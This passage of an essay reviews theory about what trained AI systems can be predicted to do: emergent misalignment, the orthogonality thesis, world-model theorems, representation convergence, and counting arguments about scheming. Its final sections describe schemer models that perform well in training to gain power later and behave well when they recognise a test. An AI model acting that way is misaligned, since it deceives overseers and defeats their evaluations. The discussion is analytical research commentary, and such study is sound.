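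Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found that a model's internal activity on the test questions, recorded before fine-tuning, partly predicted how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. But a forecaster presumably has to learn this relationship from already fine-tuned models.

### What each prediction needs

| Prediction | Inputs | Available before training? |
|---|---|---|
| Bound on average error | Network design and training data | Yes |
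| Pictures from a linear network | Mean and covariance of the training images | Yes |
| Pictures from a convolutional network | Network design, training images and patch sizes | All except the patch sizes |
| Success on longer inputs | Network design and the exact rule for the task | Yes, but they don't give the training length required |
| Broad behaviour after narrow fine-tuning | Probably the examples and the original model's weights | Yes, but no theory turns them into a forecast |

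Only the prediction about longer inputs can be made without real-world data, because majority and parity are defined mathematically. The predictions about pictures require the statistics of real photographs. Emergent misalignment probably depends on what a model has already learned from human writing, so a theorist who knew only the network's design and the 6,000 examples would have had little chance of predicting it.

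In principle, anyone with the weights, the examples and the training program can find out what fine-tuning will do by running it. A theory is useful if it gives the answer with less work or before anyone has built the system. Engineers often save work by testing a small model first, as they do when using scaling laws or choosing learning rates. Such a test would have been misleading here, because fine-tuning on the insecure code had almost no broad effect on weaker models. Other researchers later produced the effect in models with as few as half a billion weights, but they used different examples and already knew what to look for.

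## Which intelligent systems the constraints rule out

Even when nobody can forecast how a particular system will turn out, mathematics may show that some kinds of system are impossible, or that every system with a certain ability must have some feature. How much such a result matters in practice depends on which systems it covers. People can define many more systems than they could ever run. Of the systems they could run, a learner could find only some from the available data, and current training methods reach only some of those. This gives four sets, each inside the one before, and some systems drop out at every step:

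| System | What people can do | What they can't do |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Define it | Run it |
| A program that decrypts messages with a secret 128-bit key | Run it, if they know the key | Learn it from examples |
| A rule that lights a lamp when an odd number of ten particular switches out of 100 are on | Learn it from about 110 error-free examples, using algebra | Expect ordinary network training to find it from those examples |

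An impossibility proof about a class of systems also applies to every subset of that class. No learner beats chance on unseen cases when its performance is averaged equally over all functions, so no neural network does either. An existence proof may not apply to a subset. The definition of AIXI shows that some agent has the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure, but not that a trained network could come close. Proportions can also differ between a class and its subsets. Nearly all functions of seven binary inputs are complex, yet networks with random weights compute the simple ones far more often than their share of all functions would suggest.

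### Any goal with any level of intelligence

People sometimes forget these distinctions when they discuss the *orthogonality thesis*. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues, with some caveats, that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal (a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake). He calls the two orthogonal because he thinks they can vary independently, like the axes of a graph.

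The thesis is easy to defend for systems that people can define. AIXI learns and plans the same way whether its reward comes from curing diseases or making paperclips, so changing its goal doesn't make it less capable. The few exceptions include an agent whose goal is to stay ignorant, which can't become very knowledgeable without failing at that goal, and an agent with a kilobyte of memory, which can't store a goal that takes a megabyte to describe.

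Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version of the orthogonality thesis and treats impractical agents such as AIXI separately from agents that could physically exist. He also argues that if people can build human-level AI, they can build it with any goal. This step is doubtful for neural networks, because engineers can train a capable network without knowing how to choose its goals. *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, notes that much depends on "could be" in Bostrom's supposition that a superintelligent AI could be programmed with stable final goals. Companies train their language models instead of programming goals into them, and the thesis doesn't specify which goals training will produce.

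Goals and abilities may therefore be correlated in trained systems even if Bostrom is right. In emergent misalignment, for example, training a model in one narrow skill also changed its apparent values. Bostrom's thesis still undermines the hope that an AI will have good goals simply because it is intelligent. Anyone who expects good goals needs an argument about how people will build or train the system.

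### What competence requires

Another way to find constraints is to start from what an agent can do and work out what information it must contain. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent must contain an internal representation of the world if it is good enough at a wide range of goals that take several steps. Rodney Brooks had argued in 1991 that a robot can behave intelligently without such a representation, because the world is its own best model.

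The proof assumes an environment with a finite number of states, where the agent can reach any state from any other. The agent sees the current state and chooses between at least two actions. The next state depends on chance, with probabilities fixed for each state and action. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as "eventually reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. For every goal up to some depth n, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible, where δ is its failure rate. The proof doesn't depend on how the agent was built or trained, but it assumes that the agent never chooses at random.

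Suppose a robot's push opens a sticky door with probability p, and the door closes again each time. An investigator wants to find p by watching what the robot chooses, without touching the door. She offers the robot two goals, each involving 100 pushes. The "few" goal is for the door to open at most r times, and the "many" goal is for it to open more than r times. Before it starts pushing, the robot commits to a goal by pressing a red button for "few" or a blue one for "many".

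A perfect robot picks whichever goal is more likely to succeed. If p is 0.7 and r is 69, "few" succeeds about 45% of the time, so the robot presses blue. If r is 70, "few" succeeds about 54% of the time, so it presses red. The investigator repeats the question for each value of r, finds that the robot switches at 70, and infers that p is about 0.7. Similar questions about every action in every state give her a complete *world model*, which here means an estimate of all the probabilities.

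The method also works with a robot that makes mistakes. If δ is 0.5, the robot may choose the less likely goal as long as it is at least half as likely as the other. This can happen only when r is between 68 and 71, so the investigator still finds p to within about 0.02. In general, if P is the true probability of a transition and P̂ is the estimate,

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For a probability of 0.7, a perfect agent with goals up to depth 101 must contain an estimate that is off by at most 0.065. If the goals go up to depth 10,001, even an agent that achieves them only a tenth as often as the best possible agent must contain an estimate that is off by at most about 0.02.

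The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If something happens once in 1,000 tries, the error bound for the perfect agent at depth 101 is 0.0045, more than four times the probability. A competent agent could therefore know almost nothing about a rare accident. Richens and colleagues also prove that nobody can recover any of the probabilities from an agent whose goals concern only the next state, because such an agent needs to know which action is best but not how likely it is to work.

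The agents used to test the method were trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for any of them. Even so, the error in the recovered model shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n was the depth up to which the agent did well on average.

The requirement that an agent do well at *every* goal is the weakest part of the argument. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, prove that it becomes impossible to meet as goals get deeper, at least for an imperfect agent that considers only its goal and the current state. Small losses multiply, so an agent that does each step 99% as well as the best possible agent will succeed less than half as often over 69 steps. They therefore prove a local version, in which success at goals that test one transition shows that the agent has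 accurate information about that transition. An agent may have an accurate model of a login page and a completely wrong model of pages it never needs. Their procedure for certifying this accuracy requires a measurement of the transition's true probability.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and to agents that can't see the full state. He also shows that goals with only two alternatives are enough for agents that don't choose at random. The extension to hidden states is odd, as he acknowledges. The goals in the proof have no time limit, so apart from the opening choice between buttons, an agent can achieve them by moving at random until it reaches the right place, and it may not be able to tell that it has succeeded. Cifuentes thinks a penalty for slowness might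 make the result false.

The theorem also doesn't show that an agent uses its model to plan. An enormous table that listed the right button for every question would contain the same information, and Brooks might not count the table as a representation. The theorem does rule out an agent that is competent over many steps but has no information about its surroundings. That information has to come from the agent's own experience, from its designer or from evolution. Nobody can train an agent to achieve a wide range of long-term goals in an environment if the way it works can't be learned from the available data.

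### Whether different learners converge

Two agents that are competent in the same environment must contain roughly the same probabilities, but they could store them in completely different ways. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks trained on different data for different purposes are instead converging on similar representations, which form a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real objects.

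A network represents each input as a list of numbers, so some inputs are closer together than others. To compare two networks, Huh and colleagues found each input's nearest neighbours in each network and calculated the share that the two networks had in common. Among 78 vision models, those that solved more of a standard set of tasks had more neighbours in common with one another. Huh and colleagues also gave pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and their captions to language models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models.

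They suggest three reasons for this. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to find the best one, and the bias towards simple functions may lead different networks to the same choice. They also prove that in an idealised world, where each event has exactly one picture and one caption, certain networks that learn which observations occur together end up with the same similarities whether they learn from pictures or captions. Real captions leave out most of what is in a picture, and the agreement was higher when the captions were more detailed.

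Agreement between language and vision models reached only 0.16, on a scale where identical lists of neighbours score 1. Unrelated models would score about 0.01 with 1,024 pairs and ten neighbours each, so 0.16 is well above chance, but it also means that 84% of the neighbours were different. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is strong agreement with some noise or mostly disagreement.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that some of the apparent convergence came from how researchers measured it. Wider networks use more numbers to represent each input, which raises some similarity scores even when the networks have nothing in common. Deeper networks can also raise scores, because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers. Two networks with 12 layers each have 144 pairs, while two with 48 layers each have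 2,304. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues randomly shuffled which caption went with which picture, recalculated the scores many times, and counted only agreement above what chance would usually produce.

This correction greatly weakened the trend for measures that compare all the distances. For linear CKA, a common measure of this kind, the correlation between agreement and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For the measure based on shared neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. The networks increasingly matched in which inputs were neighbours, but not in how far apart the inputs were. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which inputs are near each other.

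Points at 0, 1, 3 and 7 on a line have the same nearest neighbours as points at 0, 1, 10 and 100, but very different distances. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) notes that the idealised analysis by Huh and colleagues implies agreement about distances, while their main measure compares only which inputs are neighbours. Their experiments therefore left part of the theory untested. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) warns against concluding too much from the contrast between local and global measures, because the measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale.

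*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects on philosophical grounds that even perfect agreement wouldn't show that the networks had found the structure of reality. People decide what to photograph and how to describe it, so networks trained on photographs and captions could converge on human interests. Huh and colleagues accept that models could also become more alike because AI researchers often try to imitate human reasoning and prefer designs that suit existing chips. They also limit their hypothesis to systems that do many tasks. A network that only predicts protein structure may have little in common with one that only keeps a car in its lane.

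Diffusion models converge much more closely. In *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained networks of different designs on the same photographs and started them from the same noise, adding no further randomness. The networks often produced nearly identical pictures. Those trained on few photographs did so by copying the training set, but those trained on many made the same new pictures. Different designs can therefore generalise in the same way, though the differences between Levine and Weiss's U-Nets showed that this doesn't happen in all conditions.

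Zhang, Zhou and colleagues didn't find this agreement in two other kinds of image generator, GANs and VAEs, and they infer that these learn the distribution of images less well. That doesn't follow, because two GANs can learn the same distribution and still turn the same noise into different images. Suppose half the training pictures show cats and half show dogs. One GAN could turn positive noise into cats and negative noise into dogs, another could do the reverse, and both would produce the right mixture. Diffusion training doesn't allow this variation, because the best way to remove noise at each step depends only on the images and the kind of noise. The agreement is therefore strong evidence about learners with the same data and training goal, but weak evidence about learners in general.

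Animals provide a test because, as far as anyone knows, they don't learn by gradient descent. The last common ancestor of octopuses and people lived more than 500 million years ago and probably had a very simple nervous system. Octopuses can nevertheless learn to open jars, and most of their neurons are in their arms. Crows can plan and make tools, although their brains lack the layered cortex of mammals. These cases show that flexible learning can evolve in several ways and doesn't require one particular brain layout. They are weaker evidence that evolution is likely to produce intelligence, because jellyfish have survived for just as long without a brain. These animals also all have neurons and evolved on the same planet, so either fact could explain their similarities.

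Richens and colleagues offer an explanation for such abilities. An animal must choose the right route without practice if a mistake could kill it. To do that, it needs a model of its surroundings, which can also support planning and imagination. They think this explanation could make theories based on social life or uncertain food supplies unnecessary. It fits the octopus, which lives mostly alone. But the theorem shows only what a competent animal must have, and biologists still have to explain why evolution favoured such competence in some lineages but not others.

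### Counting the goals that fit

Some AI safety researchers have tried to estimate which goals a trained system will have by counting the goals that fit its training. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) defines a *schemer* as a model that performs well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power later. Suppose engineers train a model until it behaves helpfully. A model that wants to help people would behave this way, but so would one that wants nearly anything else in the long run and expects good behaviour to get it more power. Schemers could have many more goals than models that want to help, so by this argument training will probably produce a schemer.

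Carlsmith relies on more than the count. He gives a subjective probability of about 25% that scheming will account for much of the good performance of a goal-directed model that is somewhat better than humans and understands its own situation. The estimate assumes that engineers use standard methods to train the model on varied, long tasks, so it applies to the systems that such training reaches, whereas the count covers every goal that anyone can define.

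Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the count means nothing unless each goal is equally likely. They point out that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalise, because nearly all the functions that fit a network's training data do badly on new cases. In a later discussion, Belrose said that rejecting this equal weighting is enough to defeat the argument. Belrose and Pope also attack *goal realism* because it is the most plausible defence of the equal weighting. Goal realism is roughly the view that a goal is a distinct thing inside a system and not just a pattern in its behaviour.

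Some critics replied that the argument doesn't need equal weights. In a looser version, scheming is worth taking seriously because so many kinds of goal lead to it, even without assigning it an exact probability. Others said that networks avoid overfitting only because engineers spent years learning how to prevent it, and that nobody has yet done the same for scheming. This is partly right, since people chose the designs that work. But the networks that Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained without regularisers still generalised well, so deliberate prevention can't be the whole explanation.

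*Counting arguments in AI safety* gives the general form of these arguments. If a space contains many more Xs than Ys, an X is much more likely, unless there is a strong reason to expect a Y. A learner's inductive bias can be such a reason. Suppose that one 40-bit rule and a thousand 60-bit rules all fit the training data, and that each rule's prior probability is proportional to 2 to the power of minus its length in bits. The short rule then has 2²⁰ (about a million) times the weight of each long rule, so it outweighs all thousand together by about 1,049 to one. If every rule had equal weight, the long rules together would outweigh the short one by a thousand to one.

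But if 100 million long rules fit, together they would outweigh the short one by about 95 to one. The lengths depend on the language used to describe the rules, so a translation that added 20 bits to the short rule alone would remove its advantage.

It isn't clear whether schemers or helpful models have the shorter rules. "Make as many paperclips as possible" is a short goal, and a capable model could infer that it should behave well during training. A full account of what people want might be much longer. But a schemer has to keep track of both its own goal and what its trainers want to see, which takes extra computation. Networks can do only a limited amount of computation per symbol, so training could favour the helpful model even if its rule is longer.

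Measurements of networks' biases show that equal weighting poorly describes what networks learn. But these measurements don't show which goals training favours, because they come from simple tasks where researchers could estimate each function's complexity. Nobody has a comparable measure for a language model's goals, and emergent misalignment suggests that the length of a goal's English description is a poor substitute.

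Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a neural-network agent on a video game in which it had to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. "Get the coin" and "go right" both fitted the training levels perfectly, so counting the goals that fit would have made them equally likely. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end, which showed that it had mostly learned to go right. A similar test for scheming is much harder to design, because a schemer that recognises the test has a reason to behave well in it.
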